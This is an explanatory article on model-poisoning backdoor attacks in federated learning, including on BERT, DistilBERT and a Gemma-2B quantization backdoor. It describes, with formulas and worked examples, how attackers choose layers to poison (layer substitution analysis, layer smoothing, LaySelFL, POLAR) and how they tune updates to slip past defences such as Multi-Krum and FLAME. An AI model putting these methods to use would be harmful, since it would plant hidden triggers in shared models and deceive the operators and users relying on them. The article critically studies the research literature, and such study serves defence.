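# How attackers choose which parts of a model to poison in federated learning

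## How federated learning works and what an attacker can target

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Many *clients* (phones, hospitals, banks) each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central *server* combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading any of it. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google later used the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and that the Chinese bank WeBank used it to predict credit risk. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, distinguish "cross-device" systems, with up to millions of clients of which a small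 fraction takes part at a time, from "cross-silo" systems, in which tens or hundreds of organisations take part every time.

Because clients keep their data private, the server's operator receives only numbers from each client and cannot inspect the data or the training behind them. Whoever controls a client can therefore send any numbers at all.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in *rounds*. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the *global model*, a long list of numbers (its parameters) written $w_t$, and sends it to the clients taking part. Client $k$ trains that copy on its own $n_k$ examples and ends up with a slightly different model, $w_k$. It sends back its *update*, the difference $g_k = w_k - w_t$. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model:

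$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round, $n$ is the total number of examples they hold, and $\alpha$ is a step size, commonly 1. When $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives exactly the weighted average of the clients' trained models. McMahan and colleagues wrote it in that form and called the procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg. In FedAvg, a client that holds 600 of a round's 6,000 examples moves the global model by one-tenth of its update.

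That dilution is weak protection, because a malicious client can multiply its update by ten so that the full change survives averaging. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that combines updates linearly tolerates even one malicious participant. However, an update ten times the normal size is easy to spot. Many defences build on this fact, and it also motivates attacks that corrupt only part of a model.

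### Kinds of attack and attacker

An attacker who controls a client can interfere at two points. In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and the client then trains on them as usual. In *model poisoning*, the attacker directly alters the update that the client sends. The two overlap because, as Cao and colleagues point out, anyone can train on corrupted examples and submit the result as a poisoned update. But only model poisoning lets the attacker choose which parts of the update to corrupt and which to leave unaltered.

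Attackers also differ in what they want. An *untargeted attack* makes the model worse on all inputs. A *backdoor* leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it give the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a *trigger*, such as a small patch of pixels. For example, the model might classify a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, classifies backdoors as data poisoning or hybrid attacks and describes model poisoning as mainly untargeted. Backdoor attacks on chosen layers don't fit neatly into that scheme, because the attacker trains on triggered examples and then edits the update. Since the attacker chooses the layers while editing the update, it makes sense to treat these attacks as model poisoning.

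The attacker's knowledge matters as much as its goal. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts adversaries by whether they have no, partial or complete knowledge of the system. Work on choosing layers mostly assumes partial knowledge. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker holds fewer than half of the clients, which can communicate freely with each other. It has full control of their data and weights and receives a copy of the global model every round. The paper's usual experiment has 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server picks ten clients per round. *POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to under 10% of clients and doesn't let it see other clients' data, their updates or the settings of the defence. The attacker in Mouri and colleagues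 has even less to work with, since each compromised device acts alone, using its own data and the sequence of global models it has received.

The least controversial of these assumptions is that the attacker has a copy of the global model, because the server has to send it out for training to work. The attacker can't see honest clients' updates, so they usually train an honest model on the malicious client's own clean data and use it as a guide. This works less well the more the clients' data differ.

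### The parts of a model

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer is a table of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. One small network that McMahan and colleagues built to read handwritten digits has four layers and 1,663,370 parameters, divided among the layers as follows.

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
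| First convolution, 32 channels | 800 | 32 | 0.05% |
| Second convolution, 64 channels | 51,200 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Fully connected, 512 neurons | 1,605,632 | 512 | 96.6% |
| Output, 10 neurons | 5,120 | 10 | 0.3% |

The coarsest target is the whole model, with all 1.66 million parameters. The next coarsest is a single layer, but layers differ so much in size that one layer out of four can hold almost all of the parameters or almost none.

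A fully connected layer is made up of *neurons*, units that each add up their inputs and pass on one number. A neuron in the third layer here has 3,136 incoming weights. Convolutional layers have *channels* instead. Each channel comes from one small filter that slides across the image and marks where its pattern occurs. In the second layer, each filter has 800 weights. The smallest unit is the single *weight*, which sets how strongly one input counts. Zhang and colleagues describe Neurotoxin, an attack at this level that changes only individual parameters that honest clients rarely update.

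Biases and batch normalisation statistics are easy to overlook as targets. A *bias* is a constant that a neuron or channel adds to its sum whatever the input, and there are few of them (618 in this network). Many larger image networks also use *batch normalisation*, a step between layers that rescales the signals using a running mean and variance gathered during training. Clients measure these statistics rather than learn them, but many implementations send them with the rest of the model, so an attacker can falsify them too.

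Researchers sometimes define a layer differently. Zhuang and colleagues count "fc1.weight", the weights of a fully connected layer without its biases, as a layer. So what it means for an attack to change "two layers" depends on how the paper counts them.

### Writing the choice as zeros and ones

The *target set* is whatever the attacker corrupts in a given round. Zhuang and colleagues write it as a vector $v$ with one entry per layer, 1 for a layer to poison and 0 for a layer to leave honest. The malicious client first trains the global model on clean data to get an honest model $w_{\text{ben}}$, then trains that model further on triggered data to get a poisoned one, $w_{\text{mal}}$. In its basic form, the model behind the submitted update is a splice of the two:

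$$\tilde{w} = v \circ w_{\text{mal}} + (1 - v) \circ w_{\text{ben}}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that each entry of $v$ multiplies its own layer. In the four-layer network, with honest layers $b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4$ and poisoned layers $m_1, m_2, m_3, m_4$, the client submits $(b_1, b_2, b_3, m_4)$ if $v = (0, 0, 0, 1)$, so only the output layer is poisoned, and submits the entire poisoned model if $v = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. The same notation works for neurons or single weights, but the vector is longer.

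The attraction of a short target set comes from simple geometry. Layers do not overlap, so the squared distance between the submitted model and the honest one is a sum over the poisoned layers alone:

$$\|\tilde{w} - w_{\text{ben}}\|^2 = \sum_{l} v_l \,\|m_l - b_l\|^2$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that poisoning moves the four layers by 1, 2, 6 and 3. Poisoning all of them puts the submitted model $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ away from the honest one. Poisoning only the output layer puts it 3 away, while poisoning only the big third layer puts it 6 away, which is only 15% less than poisoning all four. An attacker who wants to stay close to honest clients therefore has to consider which layers to poison as well as how many.

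Besides distance, the attacker has to consider whether the backdoor still works after the splice. Layer $m_4$ was trained alongside $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, so the backdoor may not survive when honest layers feed it instead. The attacker can test a splice on triggered examples before sending it, but cannot test every possible splice. Four layers allow 16 vectors, and each further layer doubles the count, which is why Yu and colleagues dismiss full enumeration for deep networks. The attacker therefore needs a *selection rule*, a procedure for deciding what goes into the target set.

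### What the server checks

Most of the standard defences replace or adjust the plain average. *Multi-Krum* scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours among the other updates, then averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Krum, the method it extends, keeps only the lowest-scoring update. *FLTrust* trains on a small clean dataset held by the server. It weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches the server's own update, with zero weight if the angle between them is 90 degrees or more, and rescales every update to the same length. *FLAME* (2021) clusters updates by angle, discards the outliers, clips the rest, and adds random noise to suppress what remains of a backdoor. *FLDetector* flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ, across rounds, from predictions based on their earlier ones. *Norm clipping* shrinks any update longer than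 a set limit down to that limit.

The *coordinate-wise median* and the *trimmed mean* combine client updates one parameter at a time. The median takes the middle value across clients, while the trimmed mean drops the few largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Neither rule computes a distance for the whole update, so the geometry above does not directly help an attacker against them. It applies to *whole-update checks*, which evaluate each update by one distance, angle or norm over all parameters, with Multi-Krum as the clearest example.

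None of these rules can guarantee recovering the honest average. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's worst-case error as the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. With ten clients, one of them malicious, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 1/8. For Multi-Krum averaging nine of the ten updates, the worst-case ratio is between 0.5 and about 2.6. The paper also gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, years after practitioners came to prefer it to Krum.

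The divisor in that ratio matters because the more honest updates differ from each other, the further a malicious one can pull the result without breaking the guarantee. Honest updates differ most when clients hold *non-IID data* (data that is not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the distribution varies from client to client. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving most clients examples of only two of the ten digits. In one setting, training took 350 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 34 when the data was shuffled. Experimenters usually set the skew with one number, but they don't all use the same scale. Higher values mean more skew for the parameter $q$ that Zhuang and colleagues use, whereas lower values mean more skew for the Dirichlet distribution that Zhang and colleagues use. Both papers use the value 0.5, but it means something different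 in each.

### How researchers score an attack

The *backdoor success rate* (BSR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. With ten classes, Zhuang and colleagues treat anything below 10% as a failed attack. The rate can vary a lot from round to round, so it matters whether a paper reports the best round or an average. When Yu and colleagues tested a standard backdoor against the FLARE defence on VGG19, an image network, the BSR reached 96% in the best of the last ten rounds but averaged 46% across all ten.

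Researchers measure untargeted attacks by the *error rate*, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong. Cao and colleagues report that an attack tailored to Krum raised the error rate of a Krum-protected digit classifier from 0.10 to 0.90. They also report that with FLTrust as the defense, the error rate was 0.04 under every attack they tried on that task.

The *malicious acceptance rate* (MAR) and *benign acceptance rate* (BAR) are the shares of malicious and honest updates that a defence accepts. When Zhuang and colleagues ran an ordinary backdoor attack against Multi-Krum on the image network ResNet18 with IID data, the MAR was 0% and the BAR was only 44.4%. The low BAR may simply reflect a quota, since both figures are consistent with a server that accepts four out of ten updates when nine are honest. If the malicious update were accepted every time, only three places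 would remain for honest updates and the BAR would fall to 33.3%. Under a fixed quota, the BAR therefore adds little information beyond the MAR.

### What attackers and researchers disagree about

An attacker must decide which components to poison. Some attackers target backdoor-critical layers, the layers whose poisoned weights the backdoor needs in order to work. Others pick individual parameters, and some change every layer a little. The attacker must also decide how many components to poison, since each addition may strengthen the attack but also moves the update further from honest ones. Because the model keeps changing during training, the attacker also has to set the *re-selection interval*, the number of rounds a target set stays in use before the attacker chooses again. All of these choices depend on how the server checks updates. A change too small to notice in a distance computed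 over 1.66 million parameters may be obvious to a defender who examines the layers one at a time.

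## Choosing the layers that carry the backdoor

Zhuang and colleagues argue that a backdoor depends on only a few of a network's layers, so an attacker who can find those layers needs to poison only them. They first show this on a small convolutional network that recognises clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures. They trained the network on clean data, trained a copy of it further on pictures with a trigger, and then swapped layers between the two. Putting a clean layer into the poisoned copy lowered the backdoor success rate (BSR) only when the layer was "fc1.weight", the weights of the first fully connected layer. Moving the poisoned fc1.weight into the clean network created a working backdoor, but moving all the other layers did not.

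The result is clear, but this network is a poor example of a backdoor that depends on only a small part of the model. By the layer sizes listed in the paper, fc1.weight holds about 98% of the network's weights, so an attacker who poisons it alone still changes almost the whole model. ResNet18 is a better example. Zhuang and colleagues counted its weights and biases separately, for a total of 62 layers, and found that between 4 and 10 were critical, depending on how they trained the model.

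### Layer substitution analysis

A malicious client needs only its own data and the global model to find critical layers. It holds back some examples for testing, trains a copy of the global model on clean data to get $w_{\text{ben}}$, and then trains a copy of $w_{\text{ben}}$ on poisoned data to get $w_{\text{mal}}$. The two copies therefore differ only by the poisoned training.

The client then replaces one layer of the poisoned copy with its clean version, measures the BSR, puts the poisoned layer back and moves on to the next. Each layer $l$ gets a score equal to the fall it caused:

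$$\Delta_l = \text{BSR}(w_{\text{mal}}) - \text{BSR}(w_{\text{mal}} \text{ with layer } l \text{ taken from } w_{\text{ben}})$$

Next the client starts from the clean copy and swaps in poisoned layers, highest score first, testing after each swap. It stops when the BSR reaches a fraction $\tau$ of the poisoned copy's BSR. The layers it has swapped in by then are the backdoor-critical ones.

Here is an invented example with four layers, in which the poisoned copy has a BSR of 95%.

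| Layer replaced with its clean version | BSR afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (output) | 30% | 65 points |
| Third | 60% | 35 points |
| Second | 90% | 5 points |
| First | 94% | 1 point |

With $\tau = 0.9$, the threshold is $0.9 \times 95\% = 85.5\%$. The client puts the poisoned fourth layer into the clean copy and gets a BSR of 55%, which is too low. It adds the poisoned third layer and gets 88%, so it stops. The target set contains the third and fourth layers, and the selection vector is $v = (0, 0, 1, 1)$.

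The choice of $\tau$ can change which layers the client selects. Zhuang and colleagues use 0.95, which would put the threshold at 90.25% and require a third layer. They found that the attack worked across the values of $\tau$ they tried, although a higher value adds more layers and makes detection more likely. The client can also simulate the server's check locally and, if the simulation rejects the planned update, drop layers until it accepts.

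The method takes far fewer tests than trying every combination of layers. For 62 layers, the ranking takes 62 tests and the second stage takes at most another 62, whereas there are about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ possible target sets. Once the two copies are trained, the tests require no further training.

### What the ranking misses

Replacing layers one at a time works well if the backdoor needs several layers at once. If it needs both layer A and layer B, replacing either one breaks it, so both rank high. The method works poorly if either layer is enough on its own, because replacing only one leaves the backdoor success rate (BSR) unchanged. Both layers then look irrelevant, even though replacing them together would destroy the backdoor.

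*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same problem in experiments that swap a network's activations instead of its weights. Knocking out components one at a time finds all of them when every one is needed (an AND arrangement), but misses them when any one is enough (an OR arrangement). Restoring components one at a time finds those in an OR arrangement but misses those in an AND arrangement.

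The second stage of layer substitution analysis partly fixes this, because the client keeps adding layers until the backdoor works. Suppose A and B are interchangeable, replacing a third layer, C, lowers the BSR by 15 points, and replacing a fourth, D, lowers it by 2. The client adds C first, then D, then A. If the BSR is 12% after adding C, still 12% after D, and 92% after A, the client stops with all three layers. C and A would have been enough, but the procedure has no step for removing useless layers.

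The method finds a set of layers that is large enough to carry the backdoor on the client's test data, but it may not be the smallest such set. Because the order is fixed in advance, the client doesn't stop when it reaches a layer that helps only once a later layer is added.

Small test sets make the ranking less reliable. CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs that Zhuang and colleagues use for ResNet18, has 50,000 training images, or 500 per client when split among 100 clients. If a client tests on 100 triggered images, each image counts for one percentage point, so D's 2-point fall in the example would come from just two images. Because of such noise, useless layers could rank above useful ones. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that the rule picks many different layers and sometimes too many, though they attribute the problem to the rule ignoring how layers depend on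 each other.

Zhuang and colleagues write that omitting even one critical layer leads to a low BSR, but when they randomly removed 60% of the layers they had identified, the attack kept a high BSR. One explanation is that the sets contain spare layers, as in the example. Another is that the backdoor builds up over many rounds, so an omission in one round has little effect if the global model already holds part of the backdoor. If so, the analysis gets harder to interpret as an attack proceeds. The supposedly clean copy starts from a global model that the attacker has already influenced, so it may need fewer poisoned layers to reach the threshold than a fresh model would.

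### Evidence from other models and triggers

Zhuang and colleagues found a small set of critical layers in each image network they tested, including ResNet, DenseNet and EffNet. These layers were almost always tables of weights and never biases. In the small Fashion-MNIST network, the result stayed the same when they moved the trigger elsewhere in the picture.

Training settings moderately affected the number of critical layers. On ResNet18 with a learning rate of 0.1, the number stayed at 4 or 5 whether the poisoned training lasted 20 epochs (passes through the data) or 50. With a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from 7 to 10. Even 10 layers is 16% of the network's 62.

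The kind of trigger mattered much more. In ResNet18, 9% of layers were critical with a fixed pattern and 7% (three layers) with an Instagram-style colour filter. With dynamic triggers, which are generated by a second neural network and vary between inputs, 41% (seventeen layers) were critical. These percentages seem to exclude biases, since ResNet18 has 41 layers without them. An attacker with a dynamic trigger therefore benefits much less from choosing layers.

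It is less clear whether critical layers stay the same when a network starts from different random weights. Zhuang and colleagues state that they do, but the caption of the supporting figure describes repeated analyses from the same starting weights. These repeats show that the method is stable, but they don't show that separately initialised networks share their critical layers.

These counts don't show how much of the model the attacker changes, because layers differ in size. In ResNet18, the final layer's weight matrix has 5,120 entries, under 0.05% of the model, while each of the largest convolutional layers has about 2.4 million, or 21%. A critical set of five layers could include layers of either size.

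The best evidence that the critical layers are special comes from a control in which Zhuang and colleagues poisoned the same number of other layers and the attack worked much less well. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a defence, adds some support with its observation that malicious clients push certain layers in a different direction than honest clients do. In every round, the server measures how much the clients' updates disagree in direction at each layer and groups clients using only the layers where disagreement is unusually high. This shows that poisoning can affect some layers more than others. It's weaker evidence that the backdoor needs those layers, because a layer can move a lot during poisoned training without being necessary, and differences in honest clients' data also cause disagreement.

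### Retraining the transplanted layers

Layer substitution places poisoned layers among clean layers they were not trained with. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar et al., 2026) attributes losses in backdoor success rate (BSR) and in accuracy on ordinary inputs to this mismatch.

Their Layer Smoothing Attack selects layers by the same substitution analysis, with $\tau = 0.8$. The client then freezes the clean layers and trains only the transplanted ones on triggered data for a few more epochs, so that they work with the clean layers. In the four-layer example, the threshold would be 76% and the client would still choose the third and fourth layers. It would then freeze the first two and try to raise the splice's BSR above 88%. The lower threshold makes sense here because retraining can recover some of the missing BSR.

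Foroughi and colleagues compared this attack with the original on three networks, each under four to six ways of combining updates. The new attack had a higher BSR in all 16 comparisons, by a median of about 6 percentage points. The largest gain was for VGG19 under Multi-Krum, where the BSR rose from 57% to 88%.

These numbers come from each attack's best run, and the baseline is uncertain. For VGG19 under Multi-Krum with the same degree of data skew, Zhuang and colleagues report an average of 76% for their own attack, which would cut the gain to 12 points. The difference between the two papers' results doesn't always favour the new attack. Under FLAME, the original attack reached 93% on VGG19 in Foroughi and colleagues' experiments but averaged 61% in the original paper.

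Results under plain averaging are the fairest test of whether retraining helps, since no defence is filtering the updates.

| Network, plain averaging | Original attack, as Zhuang and colleagues report it | Original attack, as Foroughi and colleagues report it | Layer Smoothing Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89% | 85% | 97% |
| VGG19 | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| Small convolutional network | 79% | 83% | 100% |

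The improvement holds with either baseline. It is largest on the small network, where an ordinary backdoor that poisons every layer already reached 99.9%. Poisoning only the critical layers had evidently made the attack less effective there, although part of the loss may come from a disguise setting that Zhuang and colleagues used on that dataset to halve the strength of the poisoned layers.

One limitation is that the client chooses the layers before retraining them. The analysis ranks each layer by its performance in the fully poisoned copy, so it might never select a layer that performs badly straight after the transplant but could do well once it has adapted.

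### Scoring layers by how far they move

*Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LaySelFL, an attack that chooses layers by comparing how far each layer's parameters move during clean training and during poisoned training, without swapping any layers. The scoring rule and detailed results described below come from a third-party summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes.

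The client trains the global model for $N$ epochs on clean data and, separately, for $N$ epochs on backdoor data. It measures movement by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute change in every parameter. Each layer's score has two parts:

$$S(l) = S_d(l) + S_c(l)$$

The dynamic part, $S_d$, compares the layer's average movement per epoch in the two training runs. The convergence part, $S_c$, is the distance between the layer's final parameters in the clean and poisoned models. The client ranks the layers by $S$ and takes the top $k$.

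For example, suppose that a layer moves by an average of 2 units per epoch in clean training and 5 in poisoned training, and that its two final versions are 9 units apart. If $S_d$ is the extra movement due to poisoning, as the summary's wording suggests, then $S_d = 3$ and the layer scores $9 + 3 = 12$. But the summary's formula subtracts the poisoned average from the clean one, which gives $S_d = -3$ and a score of $9 - 3 = 6$. The order of subtraction is probably a mistake, because it would lower the scores of the layers that poisoning disturbs most.

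More seriously, this score, unlike layer substitution analysis, involves no test of the backdoor. It can be high for a layer that changes a lot without affecting the attacker's chosen output, and low for one where a small change has a large effect. The L1 distance also favours large layers unless the attacker corrects for size, and the summary mentions no correction. In ResNet18, the final layer's weights would have to move about 460 times as far on average as those of the largest convolutional layers to contribute the same distance. LaySelFL scores convolutional layers as the most sensitive in that network, which may partly reflect their size.

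By default, LaySelFL selects $k = 60$ layers for ResNet18, which has 62 layers by Zhuang and colleagues' count, or 122 if one includes the stored batch normalisation statistics and counters. It then splits the chosen layers into groups and poisons one group per round. To disguise the update, it also limits how far the parameters move.

Li and colleagues tested LaySelFL with 19 clients, six of them malicious, which is a much larger malicious share than the 10% in Zhuang and colleagues' usual experiment. They added it to two existing attacks, BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger, and A3FL, which optimises its trigger. These are some of the results on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10:

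| Defence | Attack | BSR without LaySelFL | BSR with LaySelFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | A3FL | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| Multi-Krum | BadNets | 3.0% | 53.0% |
| MultiMetric | A3FL | 1.4% | 76.2% |
| MultiMetric | BadNets | 4.2% | 18.4% |
| FoolsGold | BadNets | 98.4% | 55.2% |
| AlignIns | A3FL | 100% | 93.3% |

LaySelFL often made the original attack work again where a defence had stopped it. But confining and restraining an attack that already worked made it weaker, most obviously against FoolsGold, a defence that looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar.

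The abstract reports that LaySelFL raises the effectiveness of attacks by 25% and reduces that of defences to 4%. The first figure means that 15 more of the 60 tested combinations reached a backdoor success rate (BSR) of at least 10%. The second is the share of attacks that defences still kept below 10% BSR, down from 26.6%. BadNets under MultiMetric counts as a success even though the backdoor failed on more than four-fifths of triggered inputs.

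None of this shows that the scoring rule picks the right layers. The published comparison removes LaySelFL's other components one at a time, but every version keeps the layer selection. In one case, with four malicious clients and Multi-Krum as the defence, removing the restraint on the poisoned layers raised the BSR of BadNets from 54% to 96%, so the other components have large effects of their own. A fair test of the selection would replace the top $k$ layers with $k$ random ones and leave everything else unchanged.

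### Whether deeper layers matter more

Critical layers are not always near the output, so attackers have to analyze the model to find them, and defenders can't assume they know where to look. Zhuang and colleagues do give an intuitive reason to expect these layers near the output. Early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and later ones combine these into objects, so a rule that connects a trigger to a class seems to belong late in the network.

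Their image results partly support this. Deeper layers were more likely to be critical, and in ResNet18 the last weight matrix was critical for all three trigger patterns they tried: a square, an apple and a watermark. This is probably because that layer turns the network's final features into a score for each class. Its size can't explain the result, because it has few parameters.

But there are too many exceptions for attackers to choose layers by depth. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the critical layer was the one before the output layer. With the Instagram filter, ResNet18's last layer wasn't critical, and the three critical layers were convolutional. The last layer also wasn't critical in BERT or DistilBERT, two language models that Zhuang and colleagues trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. In a two-layer network that predicts the next word, the only critical layers were in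 the encoder, at the input end.

Evidence from outside federated learning is similarly mixed. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) examines a backdoor in the language model Gemma-2B that becomes active when someone compresses the model by storing its parameters less precisely. Applying a correction to only the early, middle or late third of the model weakened the backdoor in all three cases. The paper also cites research that finds backdoors concentrated in the middle and later layers. The two findings are compatible if the other layers also contribute, but less.

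For a patterned trigger in an image classifier, the deeper layers are a reasonable first guess for where an attacker should place the backdoor. A defender who monitors only the last layer would miss the Instagram filter attack.

### The dispute over localisation

Research on memorisation directly challenges the idea that a few layers hold a learned behaviour. When some training images are given random wrong labels, networks can learn to output those labels, but only by memorising them. Earlier work had placed this memorisation in the last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested that claim by giving 10% of training images wrong labels and looking for where the networks stored them.

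The first experiment measured how strongly the clean and mislabelled images influenced each layer during training. The mislabelled images made up only a tenth of the data but had about as much total influence as all the clean ones. That influence was not concentrated in any one layer.

They then took a fully trained network and reset one layer at a time to an earlier state. The network had learned less than 20% of the mislabelled images by epoch 30, so if a particular layer stored them, resetting it to a point before then should have erased them. Resetting the final layers made little difference. The layers that did matter varied between architectures and tended to be the same ones needed for clean images.

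The strongest evidence comes from the third experiment, in which Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting point, froze the others and retrained only that layer on clean images. For most layers, the network again gave the wrong labels it had memorised, with close to 100% accuracy, even though the retrained layer had not seen those images since its reset. The other layers must already have held the information.

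Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that resetting layers resembles the first stage of their analysis. They suggest that the results differ because a backdoor connects one trigger to one label, while memorising hard examples requires more changes to the parameters.

That reply is plausible. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, each with its own arbitrary label, whereas a single rule covers every image with a fixed trigger. Zhuang and colleagues' results on trigger types also fit this explanation, since the share of critical layers rose from 9% to 41% when the trigger varied. However, neither team tested both tasks on the same network in the same way, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

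The two papers also measure different things. Maini and colleagues changed one layer at a time, which can't detect layers that compensate for each other. Their results show that most individual layers are unnecessary for memorisation, but a small group of layers could still be sufficient. Zhuang and colleagues test for sufficiency in their second stage. Settling the matter would require transplanting layers from a network that had memorised the wrong labels into one that hadn't, and counting how many were needed to transfer the memorisation.

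Maini and colleagues did find memorisation concentrated at a finer scale. Switching off an average of 5.1 neurons or channels was enough to change the network's prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. Those neurons were scattered over several layers. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* similarly reports that in image networks trained without labels, memorisation increases with depth, but the units that memorise most occur throughout the network. If backdoors behave in the same way, a whole layer is an imprecise target, because most of its parameters would be unrelated to the trigger.

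Where a network stores something also depends on how it was trained. Maini and colleagues reserved certain neurons for memorisation by activating them only on particular examples. Switching those neurons off later cut accuracy on CIFAR-10's mislabelled training images from 99.3% to 3.1%, but on the clean ones only from 99.9% to 90.8%. The Layer Smoothing Attack does something comparable by freezing most of the model and training the backdoor into the remaining layers. An attacker with that much control over training may be able to choose where the backdoor goes, so a defender can't assume that only the layers identified by substitution analysis could carry it.

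## Learning which layers to choose from trial and reward

Layer substitution analysis ranks layers by removing them one at a time, but how much a layer contributes depends on which other layers the attacker poisons with it. Yu and colleagues object to fixed rules mainly for this reason. A network with $N$ layers has $2^N$ possible target sets. A rule that ranks the layers once and then adds them in order can reach only $N$ of the non-empty sets, or 62 for ResNet18. Gradient descent can't search the rest because each layer is either in the set or out of it, which leaves no gradient to follow. Their attack, POLAR, uses reinforcement learning instead. The client tries many sets, gives each a numerical reward and shifts towards the choices that scored well.

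A malicious client can find interchangeable layers by testing random sets of layers, but not by removing layers one at a time. Suppose that either layer A or layer B is enough to carry the backdoor, and that the client tests sets that include each layer half the time. Every set with A carries the backdoor, while sets without A carry it only if they contain B. The same is true of B with the roles reversed, so the client credits both layers. Once nearly every set contains B, A adds almost nothing, and a penalty on large sets can remove it.

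Random testing works less well when a backdoor needs many layers at once. If it needs five, only one random set in 32 contains all of them, so a batch of 50 sets has one or two that do.

### How POLAR works

In each round the malicious client trains a clean model $w_{\text{ben}}$ and a poisoned model $w_{\text{mal}}$, as in layer substitution. It also keeps a number $\theta_l$ for each layer $l$, called a logit, which sets the probability of poisoning that layer:

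$$p_l = \sigma(\theta_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_l}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and positive logits give higher ones. The client draws $K$ target sets by tossing a separate weighted coin for every layer. It builds the spliced model for each set and measures its backdoor success rate (BSR) on its own triggered data. To raise the expected BSR, it estimates this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D_\theta}[\text{BSR}(S)] \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{BSR}(S_k) \sum_{l=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log P_{\theta_l}\big(S_k^{(l)}\big)$$

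Here $\theta$ is the list of all the logits, $D_\theta$ is the distribution of target sets they produce, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. $S_k$ is the $k$-th set drawn, and $S_k^{(l)}$ is 1 if it includes layer $l$ and 0 if not. $P_{\theta_l}(S_k^{(l)})$ is the probability of that choice, either $p_l$ or $1 - p_l$. $\nabla_\theta$ is the rate of change with respect to each logit. This is REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes the choices in each set more likely in proportion to how well the set scored.

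In practice the client minimises a loss $L$ that also includes a penalty:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \Big( S_k^{(l)} \log p_l + \big(1 - S_k^{(l)}\big) \log(1 - p_l) \Big)\, r_k + \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{N} \log p_l$$

The reward $r_k = \text{BSR}(S_k) - \text{BSR}(w_{\text{mal}})$ compares the splice with the fully poisoned model, so it is usually negative. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes every layer's probability down.

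After $T$ steps, the client poisons the layers whose probabilities exceed a cut-off and submits the splice. The next round starts from the final logits. Yu and colleagues use $K = 50$, $T = 10$, $\lambda = 10$ and a step size of 0.01.

POLAR decides whether to include each layer by an independent coin toss, so the learned probabilities can't represent a rule such as "layer A or layer B, but not both". Interactions between layers affect these probabilities only through each layer's reward, which depends on the other layers in the sampled sets.

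### One update, and what the penalty demands

Take a single layer with $\theta_l = 0$, so $p_l = 0.5$, and two sampled sets. The set with the layer earns $-0.1$ and the set without it earns $-0.6$. For each sample, the reward's contribution to the logit works out as $r_k (S_k^{(l)} - p_l)$:

$$(-0.1)(1 - 0.5) + (-0.6)(0 - 0.5) = -0.05 + 0.30 = +0.25$$

Both rewards are negative, but leaving the layer out was worse, so the logit rises. The penalty subtracts $\lambda(1 - p_l)$, which is 0.05 if $\lambda = 0.1$. With a step size of 1, the logit moves to 0.20 and the probability to about 0.55.

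By the same arithmetic, the paper's own settings are strict. With 50 samples and a probability of 0.5, the reward raises the logit by an average of 12.5 times the difference in BSR between sets with and without the layer, while the penalty lowers it by 5. If BSR runs from 0 to 1, a layer must therefore add more than 0.4, or 40 percentage points, for its probability to rise. The required gain grows as the probability falls, so a layer whose probability drops early has difficulty recovering.

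Doubling $\lambda$ to 20 would raise the threshold to 80 points, which few layers could meet. When Yu and colleagues tried this on ResNet18 against the RLR defence, the average BSR fell from 91% to 38%. POLAR still chose five layers, so it must have chosen worse ones. With no penalty, it chose eight layers and reached a BSR of 76%.

They also found that smaller batches lowered the average BSR, to 47% with 25 samples and 32% with 10, which they attribute to noisy estimates. But the loss sums rewards over the batch without dividing by its size, so halving the batch changes the balance between reward and penalty exactly as doubling $\lambda$ does. Those two changes gave similarly poor results. The experiment can't show whether noise or an excessive penalty caused the drop.

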